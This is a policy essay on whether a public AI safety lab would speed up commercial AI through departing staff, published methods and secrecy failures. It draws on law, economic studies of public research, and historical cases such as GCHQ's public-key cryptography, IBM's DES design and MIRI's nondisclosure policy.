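A team leaving a frontier AI lab would need thousands of chips, whereas a team building a browser needs a few good programmers and some ordinary computers. The AI team would therefore have to join a large company or raise a great deal of money. Investors have been willing to provide that money. Moonshot, for example, raised more than $1.3 billion in 2024, the year after it was founded. People who leave together also have an advantage over people who leave one by one, because they already know how to divide up the work. Losing such a group could end a research programme at the lab.

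### Pay and departures at the UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government body can compete for AI researchers. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that technical staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000, and that many turned down multimillion packages at AI companies to work there.

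Even so, it has attracted senior people from the leading companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team. Between them, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Some people describe working there as a government "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to stay for a whole career.

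The departures that have become public don't fit the simplest spillover worry, which is that staff will take their knowledge of training models to companies. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving explains that he is leaving for family reasons and will start a non-profit in California to work on alignment. Matt Clifford, who helped to build the taskforce that became the institute, joined Anthropic in 2026 to manage its relations with governments outside North America, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic mostly gains his knowledge of how the British government works, which is valuable to the company but doesn't help it to train better models.

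There seems to be no public count of where others who left the institute have gone, so two prominent cases can't show the general pattern. They also come from a body that tests models. The Star reports that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their best models, while the institute says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if companies explain their general methods but withhold the details. Either way, the institute's staff gain little practice at large training runs. Irving, who came to think more highly of independent research while he was there, still believes that work needing full-scale reinforcement learning is easiest inside a company.

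A government lab that trained frontier models would give its staff that practice. They would then be worth far more to companies than people who test models, but the lab would probably pay them on a similar government scale. So the British experience suggests that a public lab can recruit good people, but it is a poor guide to how many would stay.

Recruiting from companies also has political risks. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was pushed out as director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. A lab that lost experienced people this way would have to rely more on beginners.

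### Researchers already move between rivals

The effect of people leaving a public lab for companies also depends on how quickly know-how would spread between companies anyway. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the leading AI companies as a tightly connected group that hires from the same small pool. In one month in 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Four co-founders left Thinking Machines, a well-funded start-up, in less than a year. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, although many may not be AI researchers.

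The same thing happens in China. Former DeepSeek researchers now lead work at ByteDance and the phone maker Xiaomi, according to Tech Buzz China, a newsletter that tracks where AI researchers studied and worked. Chinese companies have also brought researchers back from abroad. To Vima reports that Tencent hired two Tsinghua graduates from OpenAI, and that ByteDance recruited a Google researcher and built a powerful video generator within a year.

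Staff move between companies so much that a technique one company discovers will often reach its rivals within a year or two. As with published methods, people leaving a public lab would speed up commercial AI most if they knew something new to the industry, or joined a company that had never managed to hire from a leading developer. Smaller companies, which can't match the largest pay offers, might find it easier to recruit from a public lab than from a leading developer.

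### What the law can restrain

A non-compete clause bars someone from working for a competitor for a set time after leaving a job. It is the only legal limit on changing jobs that keeps a person's general skills from a competitor, because the person can't work there at all during that time.

California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has refused to enforce almost all non-compete clauses since 1872, and it now also rejects those signed in other states. If a lab in Virginia put a non-compete in its contracts, a Californian court would probably not enforce it against a departing engineer. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a federal court blocked the ban and the commission dropped its appeal the next year, so the rules still differ from state to state. Congress could override California's law by writing a waiting period for the lab's staff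 into federal law.

Britain and China are stricter with employees. British courts will enforce a noncompete clause if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs, and these clauses often last six to twelve months. Chinese law allows up to two years for senior staff and people with access to secrets, and the employer must pay them during that time. A year's delay would remove much of the value of a lab's latest methods, though not of its engineers' general skills. It would also make the lab's jobs, which already pay badly, harder to fill.

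Trade-secret law covers information that has value because it is secret and that its owner has tried to protect. This can include a data mix or an unpublished training method, but not an engineer's ordinary skill. Under the 2016 federal trade-secrets law, an American court can't stop someone from taking a job merely because of what they know. It needs evidence that they are likely to misuse a secret. Another federal law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential information, which would matter if a government lab received training plans from industry.

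Knowing that a method does not work can count as a trade secret in the United States, but an engineer who avoids a method that failed at a previous employer leaves no evidence. Disputes usually start with more visible conduct. Apple, for example, is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from people it was considering hiring.

Classification imposes a stronger duty of secrecy, which lasts after the job ends, and people who break it can go to prison. But it too covers only particular information. A physicist who leaves a weapons laboratory can't describe a warhead but can use what they learned there about running large simulations. Similarly, an engineer who leaves a classified AI project could run training for a company without revealing anything secret.

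Cooling-off rules for officials do even less to limit spillover, because governments wrote them to prevent corruption and unfair influence. In the United States, they mainly restrict former officials from lobbying the government for a new employer. Some people who handled large contracts also can't take pay from the contractor for a year. Britain can impose conditions or a waiting period on a former official's new job for up to two years. The rules would let most engineers go straight from a public lab to a company's training team, as long as they didn't deal with the government on the company's behalf.

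In practice, a lab would have to rely largely on incentives to keep staff. It could offer bonuses paid only after several years, or longer contracts with better access to chips. Axios reports that researchers care about computing power and the freedom to choose their approach as well as money, and a well-equipped public lab could offer the first two.

### Counting the people gained and lost

At any moment, a public lab's effect on the number of experienced training staff in companies is roughly

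net change = A − (E − R).

When the lab hires experts from companies, fewer experts work at companies, and those who later return only make up for that loss. The lab adds to the total number of experts at companies only by training beginners who later join companies and would not have learned the work otherwise.

Suppose a lab starts with 60 experts from companies and 140 people who are new to large-scale training. The numbers below are invented to show how the balance can change over time. The last column assumes that half the beginners would have learned the same skills at a company anyway.

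| End of year | Experts still at the lab | Former beginners now at companies | Net change if all are additional | Net change if half are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | −60 | −60 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | −10 | −25 |
| 5 | 15 | 80 | +65 | +25 |

In this example, companies are short of people at first but have more by the fifth year, so a new lab might slow commercial AI slightly before speeding it up.

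But an expert is more useful to a company than a former beginner. If one expert does as much as three former beginners, the last figure in the table changes from +25 to −5, because the 15 missing experts count as 45 people. The share of beginners who would not have entered the field without the lab is just as important. It is probably lower than it was for Wu Dao, because companies now train many people themselves, and a talented graduate whom the lab turned down would often go to one of them.

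The count also leaves out what people learn at the lab. An expert who returns to a company after three years may know about methods the company has never tried, or may have fallen behind if the lab had fewer chips. Studies of PhD graduates who move into industry offer some evidence on how much a new arrival contributes to a company, but converting any of these numbers into months of progress requires further assumptions.

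Recruitment policy could have more effect than any legal restriction on whether the lab speeds up commercial AI. If the lab hired mainly experienced people and kept them for a long time, it would take staff away from companies for most of its life. If it hired large classes of graduates on two-year contracts, it would train staff for the AI industry at public expense. Low government pay pushes a lab towards the second policy, because it can most easily afford graduates and companies can soon offer them several times as much.

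## What studies of public laboratories have measured

Slurm, the Mosaic browser and Wu Dao are well known because companies used them. Public laboratories have also written plenty of software that no company ever used, but hardly anyone writes about it, so an estimate of spillover based on famous cases will be too high. People who doubt the value of public research often complain about this selection bias. *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (Dyèvre, 2023) begins with two popular examples, the Energy Department's work on lithium batteries in the 1970s and NASA's work on growing plants in space, then notes that many people see such examples as cherry-picked.

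In medical research, estimates of how much public funding contributes to commercial products depend heavily on whether a study starts from successful drugs or from grants. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) mentions an earlier finding that over 40% of the drugs approved between 1988 and 2005 are linked by citations to research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical science. That figure leaves out grants that didn't contribute to an approved drug. The 2019 study started from the grants and found roughly one extra company patent for every two or three of them.

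Even a study that counts the failures can reach the wrong conclusion, because governments and companies both fund promising fields. Public and private research then grow together whether or not one helps the other. The best studies avoid this problem by looking at public money that a field received for reasons unrelated to its promise, such as a quirk in the funding rules or a change in Congress.

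### Patents from the Energy Department's laboratories

*Privatizing R&D* (Jaffe and Lerner, 1999) examined whether the American technology-transfer laws of the 1980s affected 23 laboratories owned by the Energy Department. It compared patenting before and after 1987, roughly when the department began to take the laws seriously. Successful patent applications rose from about 200 in 1981 to more than 450 in 1993, although research spending fell. By 1993 the laboratories were producing about as many patents per research dollar as universities.

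The laboratories' extra patents were not obviously worse than their earlier ones. Economists use citations as a rough measure of a patent's importance, because later patents cite the earlier ones they build on. Citations per patent held steady or rose slightly at the laboratories, but fell sharply at American universities, compared with similar patents, when the universities began to patent more in the 1980s.

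All the laboratories came under the new rules at about the same time, so the study can't fully separate the laws' effect from that of other changes, such as the end of the Cold War. Patents also measure only part of what a laboratory passes on. *Reinventing public R&D* (2001), the published version of Jaffe and Lerner's study, describes how Lawrence Livermore had worked with computer and laser companies since at least the 1960s. Its staff often developed prototypes with suppliers because it was cheaper to buy equipment than to make it. The laboratory claimed almost no patents on this work, and in many cases the suppliers didn't either.

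Livermore later made more formal agreements. In the late 1990s, AMD, Intel and Motorola were paying Livermore and two other laboratories $250 million over three years to develop a way of printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Manufacturers now use this method to make the most advanced AI chips, but it took about twenty years to reach mass production, and the only company that sells the machines is Dutch.

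The laboratory in Idaho shows how much incentives matter. In 1994 the department hired a new contractor, Lockheed, which gave up several million dollars in fees in return for a share of the laboratory's licensing income. That income rose from $7,000 a year in 1992 to $386,000 in 1998, and ten companies started in 1996 to use the laboratory's technology. Lockheed still lost money on the arrangement, because its share had reached only about $130,000 by late 1997.

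Jaffe and Lerner also found that laboratories run by universities had almost twice as many patents as otherwise similar ones. Laboratories that spent more of their budget on national security or basic science made fewer cooperative agreements with companies. A safety lab with a security mission and no reward for licensing would therefore probably transfer little technology through official channels, though it could still pass on a good deal through suppliers, as Livermore did.

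Patenting may not rise in proportion to a laboratory's budget. The Washington think tank ITIF (2021) summarises a study of federal laboratories by the economist Albert Link, in which 10% more research spending per 100 scientists was associated with only 1.5–2% more patent applications. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show what else the additional money bought.

Chan (2015), in *The Commercialization of Publicly Funded Science*, studied the effects of licensing national laboratories' patents to companies. He used data on more than 800 licensed patents since 2000 and compared patents by the text of their abstracts. Licensing raised the number of citations a patent received each year by 31–48%, and over 75% of the follow-on inventions came from outside the company that held the licence. So even a deal with one company can draw its competitors' attention to an idea.

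However, companies choose which patents to license and may pick ones that were about to become important anyway. Matching patents by their text can reduce this problem but can't remove it. Citations are also an imperfect record of influence, because patent examiners add many of them and the inventor may never have read the cited patents.

### How far the benefits spread

Studies of public research more broadly have better methods for separating cause from coincidence, though few of them cover government laboratories. In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) studied Energy Department grants to small companies. Some states top up these federal grants, so companies doing similar work can receive different amounts depending on their state. According to the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, an earlier version of the study compared the wording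 of the department's calls for proposals with patent classes. This let the researchers look for extra patents in each technology without relying on citations.

Myers and Lanahan estimate that for every patent produced by a company that received a US Department of Energy grant, spillovers led others to produce three more. Many of these were in technologies quite different from the ones the department had wanted to support. About 40% of the spillovers occurred outside the United States, so a national lab that speeds up AI would probably speed it up abroad too. But the grants went to companies that wanted to sell products, and a safety lab would be much further from the market. The method also can't show how the knowledge spread.

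Azoulay and colleagues used the NIH's rule for awarding grants. Committees score the applications in each scientific area, and each institute funds them in order of rank until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good. If a research area has six applications near the cutoff, three should succeed on average. If four succeed, the area has received extra money more or less by luck.

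An additional $10 million in NIH grants for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies, and half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. The count included all company patents in the affected areas, even those that didn't cite NIH work. If the grants had only replaced research that companies would have paid for, the total wouldn't have risen. The study is therefore one of the strongest on spillover from public research, but medicine is unusual because drug companies depend heavily on patents, and their patents cite scientific papers more than those in other industries do.

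Dyèvre asked whether public research also makes companies more productive. He followed listed American companies and their patents from 1950 to 2020. To measure the effect, he used changes in federal research spending caused by events such as wars, the space race and the 1973 oil crisis. Companies whose technologies overlapped most with an agency's were the most exposed to changes in its budget. He found that a 1% fall in spillovers from public research lowered productivity growth by 0.17%.

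Dyèvre estimated that spillovers from public research raised productivity three times as much as spillovers from private research. The method relies on some patent examiners being more lenient than others. Applications are assigned to examiners more or less at random, so luck partly determines which inventions are patented. Smaller companies gained more than large ones, but the data cover only listed companies, which are mostly much larger than the average business. The study's definition of public research includes government-funded work at universities and companies, so its results can't isolate the effect of government laboratories.

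### People, inventions and papers

None of these studies separates the effect of a laboratory's papers from the effect of the people it trains. In *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation* (2026), Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and three colleagues separated these effects for universities. They found that university science affects established companies mainly through PhD graduates and university patents. Papers had little direct effect on average.

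The detailed figures come from an earlier version, *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023), which covered 3,372 listed American companies from 1986 to 2015. The researchers first worked out which science mattered to each company. They matched papers to a company by the scientific fields in which it published, and counted university patents in the classes where it already held patents. To match people, they used a language model to compare the abstracts of about 770,000 PhD dissertations with those of company patents. For example, the model linked a dissertation from 2000 on the wiring inside chips to patents held by Lattice, a chip company that hired the dissertation's author the following year.

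The researchers then needed changes in public science that were unrelated to how promising a field was, so they used changes in research budgets linked to politics in Congress. A federal agency's research budget tends to be smaller when the majority party holds more of the seats on the subcommittees that set it, and larger when Democrats hold more of them. If an agency's budget rises for political reasons, companies in the fields it supports later have more graduates to hire, even if nothing about the technology has changed.

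This correction reversed one of the results. In a simple comparison, companies exposed to a larger number of relevant university patents also filed slightly more patents of their own. When the researchers used only the political changes in funding, they found that such companies filed fewer. The table shows how a large increase (one standard deviation) in each kind of public science is estimated to affect a company.

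| Increase in | Company patents | Company papers | Leading scientists employed | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant PhD graduates | +53% | +22% | +9% | +33% |
| Relevant university patents | −51% | −33% | −8% | −38%, but uncertain |
| Relevant public papers | No clear effect | No clear effect | Small at most | No clear effect |

These percentages are large partly because they correspond to large increases. For the average company, an increase of one standard deviation means two and a half times as many relevant graduates, or nearly three times as many university patents. The same estimates imply that 10% more graduates would raise a company's patents by about 3%, and that 10% more university patents would lower the company's patents by 2% to 3%.

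Graduates make research cheaper for companies because they add to the supply of people who can do it. University patents can discourage companies from doing their own research, because a company may buy an invention instead of developing one, or may have to compete with a start-up that sells it. Competition from start-ups seems to matter more, since companies' market value also fell when there were more university patents in their field. Arora and colleagues conclude that most established companies have limited ability to use an abstract idea until someone turns it into an invention or they hire someone who knows it.

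The large productivity gains Dyèvre found don't necessarily contradict this. His measure of public research combines people, inventions and ideas, so graduates could account for much of the effect. Papers may also affect companies through graduates, since a graduate student learns from hundreds of papers before joining a company. A study that treats graduates and papers as separate causes will attribute the effect of that learning to graduates.

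The weak result for papers is an average. The published version reports a stronger response to university papers in the life sciences and among companies near the technological frontier. In the earlier version, companies in the top tenth for novel patents also gained about 50% more from additional graduates than other companies did, and additional university patents hardly reduced their own patenting. Leading AI developers would probably respond like these companies because they have high absorptive capacity.

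The study could also miss the effect of a single paper that introduced an outstanding method, because it sorts papers into 25 broad scientific fields and counts every paper equally. The sample contains only listed companies, so it leaves out most start-ups, and papers may well have helped people found companies that later took business from the listed ones.

National laboratories train fewer people than universities, which may reduce their effect on industry. Arora and colleagues cite Tartari and Stern (2021), who found that more funding for universities led to more local start-ups, while more funding for national laboratories did not. They suggest this is probably because universities produce people whom new companies can hire. In this respect, a safety lab that hired mainly graduates on short contracts would resemble a university more than a traditional national laboratory.

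### Naval reactors and the Protein Data Bank

These statistics provide little information about how long transfers take or who benefits first. Two famous cases provide more detail, but both are successes, so they can't show how often transfers succeed.

The American nuclear power industry grew partly out of a military programme to build submarines. From the late 1940s, Westinghouse ran the Bettis laboratory near Pittsburgh for Hyman Rickover's naval reactor programme. A prototype submarine reactor started up in Idaho in 1953, and the submarine *Nautilus* went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. The government had meanwhile dropped plans for an aircraft-carrier reactor and asked Rickover's team to turn the work into a civilian power station, which began supplying electricity at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957.

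Westinghouse then built a reactor for a group of New England power companies. Like the submarine's reactor, it used ordinary water under high pressure to carry heat away from the fuel, as most of the world's power reactors now do. It started up in 1960, so a commercial customer had the technology about seven years after the Idaho prototype.

Westinghouse's own employees had run the laboratory, so the company didn't have to license a patent or hire anyone away from it. A formal measure can easily overlook this kind of learning. Jaffe and Lerner's data, for example, show no cooperative agreements in the 1990s between companies and either Bettis or Knolls, the other naval reactor laboratory. Such agreements didn't exist in the 1950s, but even if they had, counting them would not have captured what Westinghouse learned.

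Civilian nuclear power would have been developed without the naval submarine programme. Britain opened a nuclear station of a different design in 1956, and General Electric's first large commercial plant, which opened in 1960, used a boiling-water design that Argonne National Laboratory had tested. The naval programme probably brought one type of reactor forward by several years and may have discouraged work on others. But the government wanted companies to have the technology and initially controlled almost all knowledge of reactors, whereas in AI, companies have most of the knowledge. The closest parallel would be a safety lab run under contract by an AI company, whose staff would learn everything the lab did.

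The Protein Data Bank took much longer to affect industry. Brookhaven National Laboratory began it in 1971 with the structures of seven proteins. Scientists around the world added more, in a common format that anyone could download. By 2020 there were around 170,000 structures, and Google DeepMind used them to train AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. IFP, another Washington think tank, cites the data bank as an example of the Energy Department's long record of building data sets for public use.

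Nobody at Brookhaven in 1971 could have foreseen this use. A review before publication would have found nothing in the archive that could speed up AI, and that conclusion would have been correct for decades. Brookhaven's contribution is also easy to exaggerate. Other scientists did most of the expensive work of finding the structures, and Brookhaven started the archive jointly with a centre in Cambridge that already kept a similar one for smaller molecules. If Brookhaven hadn't taken part, someone else would probably have started an archive within a few years, long before AI companies needed it.

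AlphaFold is a specialised model, so its success is weak evidence about general-purpose AI. But the data bank shows that public data is valuable to an AI company when there is a lot of it, it is consistent, and experiments have established the right answers. A safety lab's collection of tasks with automatic graders would have the same qualities, and because companies already know how to train on such tasks, they would need months rather than fifty years to make use of it.

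### Which results apply to AI

These effect sizes don't transfer to AI. At Azoulay and colleagues' rate, a lab spending $1 billion would lead to 270 extra company patents, but no one knows how to convert patents into months of AI progress. AI companies also keep many of their best training methods secret instead of patenting them, so repeating these studies on a frontier safety lab might show almost no effect even if companies were using its methods every day.

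An even bigger difficulty is that most of these studies measure how many more inventions there were, while the worry about a safety lab is that the same inventions will come sooner. If a public lab publishes a training method a year before companies would have found it, the total number of inventions over twenty years might be the same as without the lab. A study that counted inventions would then report no spillover.

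Government also starts from a weaker position in AI than in medicine or nuclear power. The NIH paid for 28% of American medical research in 2008, not far behind the drug companies' 37%. In AI, Arora and colleagues cite figures showing that companies' share of the papers at one leading conference had already risen from 10% in 2004 to 30% in 2016. IFP says that companies working on AI for science often have more computing power, talent and money than federally funded researchers. A public lab that lagged behind companies would probably affect them less than the NIH affects drug makers.

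The general pattern of these results should apply to an AI safety lab better than the specific numbers. Trained people were important to companies in every industry that Arora and colleagues examined, including software, and the cases of Mosaic and Wu Dao support this finding. Benefits also tended to spread well beyond their intended targets, to other companies, diseases or countries. A safety lab could therefore have little control over who eventually gained from its work, even if it chose its partners carefully.

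Just as university inventions can replace companies' own research, a government lab that took on most of the difficult safety research might lead companies to do less of it themselves. The lab's net contribution to safety would then be smaller than its output suggested, even if none of its work sped up AI. There is no direct evidence of this in AI, and companies might instead need more safety researchers of their own to apply the lab's findings.

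A government that set up such a lab could collect much better evidence than economists have now. It could record where departing staff went and, as far as their new employers allowed, what they worked on. It could also choose at random which of its less sensitive training methods to publish at once and which to hold back for six months. If the methods published at once appeared in companies' models no earlier than the others, publishing was probably doing little to speed up the companies. Their secrecy would make the comparison difficult, but developers that release their models openly often describe how they trained them, so the lab could at least measure its effect on those developers.

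## Keeping the work secret, and what secrecy costs

A government worried about spillover could forbid its lab from sharing how it trains models. If nothing got out, the lab could not speed up commercial AI. States have kept valuable technical knowledge secret for decades, so the idea is worth taking seriously. But secrecy rules work better on documents than on people, and they can't stop a company from making the same discovery. They would also hold back the safety findings the lab exists to produce.

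### Ways to keep knowledge inside

In the United States, information ordinarily becomes classified only when an authorised official decides that it should be. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead made nearly all nuclear information secret from the moment it exists. The Act covers data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material for power. Officials call such information "born classified" and must act to release it. The rule also applies to private work, so inventors could in principle create information that they have no right to keep.

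The government has rarely had to enforce the rule against outsiders. In 1950, *Scientific American* destroyed 3,000 copies of an issue at the Atomic Energy Commission's request. In 1979, *The Progressive* refused to drop an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the government obtained a court order blocking it. The government gave up the case when essentially the same information appeared elsewhere.

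AI has no such rule. Ordinary classification would bind the lab's staff and contractors, but a company that found the same training method independently could use it or publish it. Congress could write a born-secret rule for AI, but safety and capability research overlap, much as basic science and technical know-how did when Congress wrote the nuclear law in 1946. An early draft of that law left basic science free and controlled only know-how. One witness objected that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion", and Congress, having failed to separate them, ended up controlling both.

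A narrower nuclear rule may be a better model. Researchers can openly study most new ways of separating isotopes until a method shows reasonable potential to produce practical quantities of weapons material. A safety lab could likewise let staff discuss a training method freely until trials on small models showed it improved general capabilities.

Compartmentation means dividing a project so that few people know the whole. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, gave people only the information their jobs required. In an AI lab, the staff who filter data could work without knowing how colleagues run the reinforcement learning. Anyone who left would then take only part of the training recipe to a new employer.

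The physicist Leo Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that rules against sharing information between groups of scientists had badly delayed the bomb. He said the rules were why American scientists failed to realise, in autumn 1940, that they could separate enough light uranium for a weapon. British scientists, who shared information more freely, reached that conclusion and told the US government in mid-1941. Szilard's estimate of the delay is one participant's guess, but others evidently found the rules a hindrance too. At least two scientists broke them to tell Robert Oppenheimer, head of the Los Alamos laboratory, about a Navy method of enriching uranium. The project then built a plant using that method, which by the Army's account shortened the war by a week.

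Compartments would hinder safety research in a similar way. To find out why a model deceives its testers, someone may have to compare the training data, the scoring rules and the test results, but compartments would keep these apart.

Isolated facilities, such as the air-gapped data centres in Hammond's plan, mainly protect files. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes armed guards, areas where staff can't take phones, and a rule that two people must approve sensitive decisions. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting model weights, says that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly with frontier models. A lab that never offered its models to the public would also keep competitors from training smaller models on their answers, as they can with the models companies sell.

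Review before publication is the mildest of these tools. In 1940, before the United States entered the war, American physicists set up a committee to read papers on nuclear fission before journals printed them. The committee sent sensitive papers to a few researchers and planned to publish them later under their original dates, so authors would still get credit. An attempt in 1939 had failed, partly because the organisers had trouble communicating with the leading French group.

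The physicists had already withheld American measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor, where it slows down neutrons. This may have mattered a great deal, because German scientists got similar measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The episode is good evidence that withholding a single number can hold back a rival. But war had cut off Germany's scientists, and no one corrected their mistake. Several AI companies would be trying similar experiments at once, and one company's error would not stop the others.

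### Public-key cryptography in Britain

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armies struggled to distribute all the keys they needed. James Ellis worked on this problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls reading a wartime Bell Telephone report about a scheme in which the receiver adds noise to the line and later subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only noise, even though the sender and receiver share no secret. Ellis saw that coded messages might work the same way if the receiver took part in the encryption, and in a 1970 internal report he proved that this was possible.

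Two younger colleagues made it practical. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, based a method on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to create a shared key in public. They openly agree on a base x and a number q, and after each calculation they keep only the remainder from dividing by q. One person picks a secret number a and sends xᵃ, and the other picks a secret number b and sends xᵇ. Each raises the number they receive to their own secret power, so both get xᵃᵇ.

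With x = 5, q = 23, a = 6 and b = 15, they send each other 8 and 19, and both end up with the key, 2. Anyone can break an example this small. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper with ordinary computers has no known practical way to find the key.

Academics who knew nothing of this work soon caught up.

| Idea | Inside GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, June 1976 | Over 6 years |
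| Method based on multiplying primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, April 1977 | Under 3½ years |
| Creating a shared key in public | Williamson, first version January 1974, simpler version August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months to nearly 3 years |

There is no sign that the idea leaked. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), calls the academics' disclosure "coincidental and inadvertent". According to *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, Diffie accepted the British claim to parallel invention. GCHQ stayed silent until December 1997, more than twenty years after the idea became public. When Diffie took Ellis to a pub in 1982 and asked about the invention, Ellis denied even being a cryptographer. One remark, "you did more with it than we did", came close to an admission, according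 to the Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*.

Ellis had also misjudged how close the outsiders were. In July 1976, after Diffie and Hellman first described the general idea, Ellis wrote in a classified paper that they had little notion of how to make it work, but they had a working method a month later. The managers of a secret AI lab could easily make the same mistake, since they would see companies' published work but not their unpublished experiments.

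Secrecy also seems to have stopped GCHQ from finding the best uses for its invention. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) argues that the agency had the mathematics but never understood its significance. Soldiers exchange messages within a chain of command, so they didn't need to deal securely with strangers, as online shoppers do. The agency also didn't think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. People outside the agency found these wider uses. Schneier goes too far, though, in saying that the British didn't see their method as an answer to the problem of managing keys, because Ellis started from that problem.

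### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

The other secret lasted much longer, although a company held it. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, with technical advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. IBM's designers knew of a powerful attack on ciphers of this kind, now called differential cryptanalysis, and built DES to resist it.

The attacker encrypts two messages, a and b, that differ in a known way. In each round, the cipher combines the message with part of the key k by an operation written ⊕, which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they don't. Since both messages meet the same key,

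(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The key cancels out, so the attacker can follow the difference between the messages without knowing the key. But the attacker can only partly predict how the tables then change the difference. Each input difference can come from 32 pairs of inputs to a table, and IBM allowed no more than eight of those pairs to produce the same output difference, so the attacker's best guess is right at most a quarter of the time. If the difference passes through ten tables and the guesses are independent, the attacker is right about all ten at most once in a million tries.

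*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) is an insider's account of what happened next. The government published the whole cipher, but after talks with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules secret. Publishing the rules would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and so would have reduced America's advantage over other countries. Outsiders published some of the ideas in 1988 and the full method in 1990, about sixteen years after IBM had it. Biham and Shamir, the best-known rediscoverers of the attack, mention in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that only shortly before their book went to the publisher did Coppersmith reveal IBM's earlier knowledge.

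IBM gave the public a safer product, DES, without explaining why it was safe. A government safety lab might want to do the same, giving companies a finished safeguard and keeping the research behind it secret. But IBM's silence led many people to suspect that DES had a hidden weakness, and Coppersmith wrote partly to dispel that suspicion. Researchers also worked out several of the secret design rules by studying the published tables. A company with a lab's safeguard on its own computers could study it just as closely.

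Differential cryptanalysis probably stayed secret longer than public-key cryptography because few people outside government were trying to break ciphers in the 1970s. AI companies employ thousands of people to look for better training methods, so the shorter gaps before outsiders rediscovered Britain's public-key methods are the better guide, and even those may be too long. Both secrets were also held by small groups whose members, unlike AI engineers, had little to gain by leaving.

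These are also cases in which secrecy held. The Manhattan Project had far more people, and Soviet spies got information from it. Oppenheimer told the Senate that by late 1944 every physicist in the country had probably guessed what Los Alamos was doing. A lab that hired hundreds of AI researchers and bought thousands of chips would find it just as hard to hide the kind of work it did.

### Safety organisations that withheld results

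Some private organisations have tried to withhold research that might speed up AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has worked on alignment since the early 2000s, made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default" in 2018. Results would stay within the institute unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

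MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) gives the institute's reasons for secrecy. MIRI wanted a better theory of how AI systems pursue goals, but couldn't tell in advance whether that theory would also help people build stronger ones. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, or probability theory, which later helped researchers develop machine learning. Staff also reported that they thought more freely in closed meetings, because they no longer had to judge whether a half-formed idea was safe to publish.

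MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, raise money, collaborate and get useful criticism. It still hired, and its *2018 in review* (2019) counts three more research staff than at the end of 2017. But MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the main secret project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame the institute's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. Outside researchers could have helped to answer that if they had seen the work.

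Most of MIRI's other research was still undisclosed by default at the end of 2020, so the policy lasted at least two years. By 2024 MIRI was prioritizing policy and public communication and had far less research to withhold. The episode shows that a small, committed group can keep its research private. It is weak evidence that secrecy would survive commercial pressure, because MIRI expected most outsiders to see no practical use in the work.

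Anthropic trains frontier models, so its policy is a closer comparison. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general, and Anthropic said it usually didn't publish this work because it didn't want to speed up progress. "Alignment capabilities" research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests whether those methods work. Anthropic also said it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it to the public.

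The restraint on releases did not last. Anthropic began to offer Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed, and from March 2024 it released models that it described as advancing the frontier. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company still withholds capabilities research for the reason it gave in 2023, because any company would keep a valuable training method from its competitors.

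The publication rule also didn't cover alignment capabilities, which Anthropic described as often economically valuable. Other companies adopted some of these, including RLHF and Constitutional AI. A government lab that copied the rule would hold back its pretraining methods but publish much of what companies could use in post-training.

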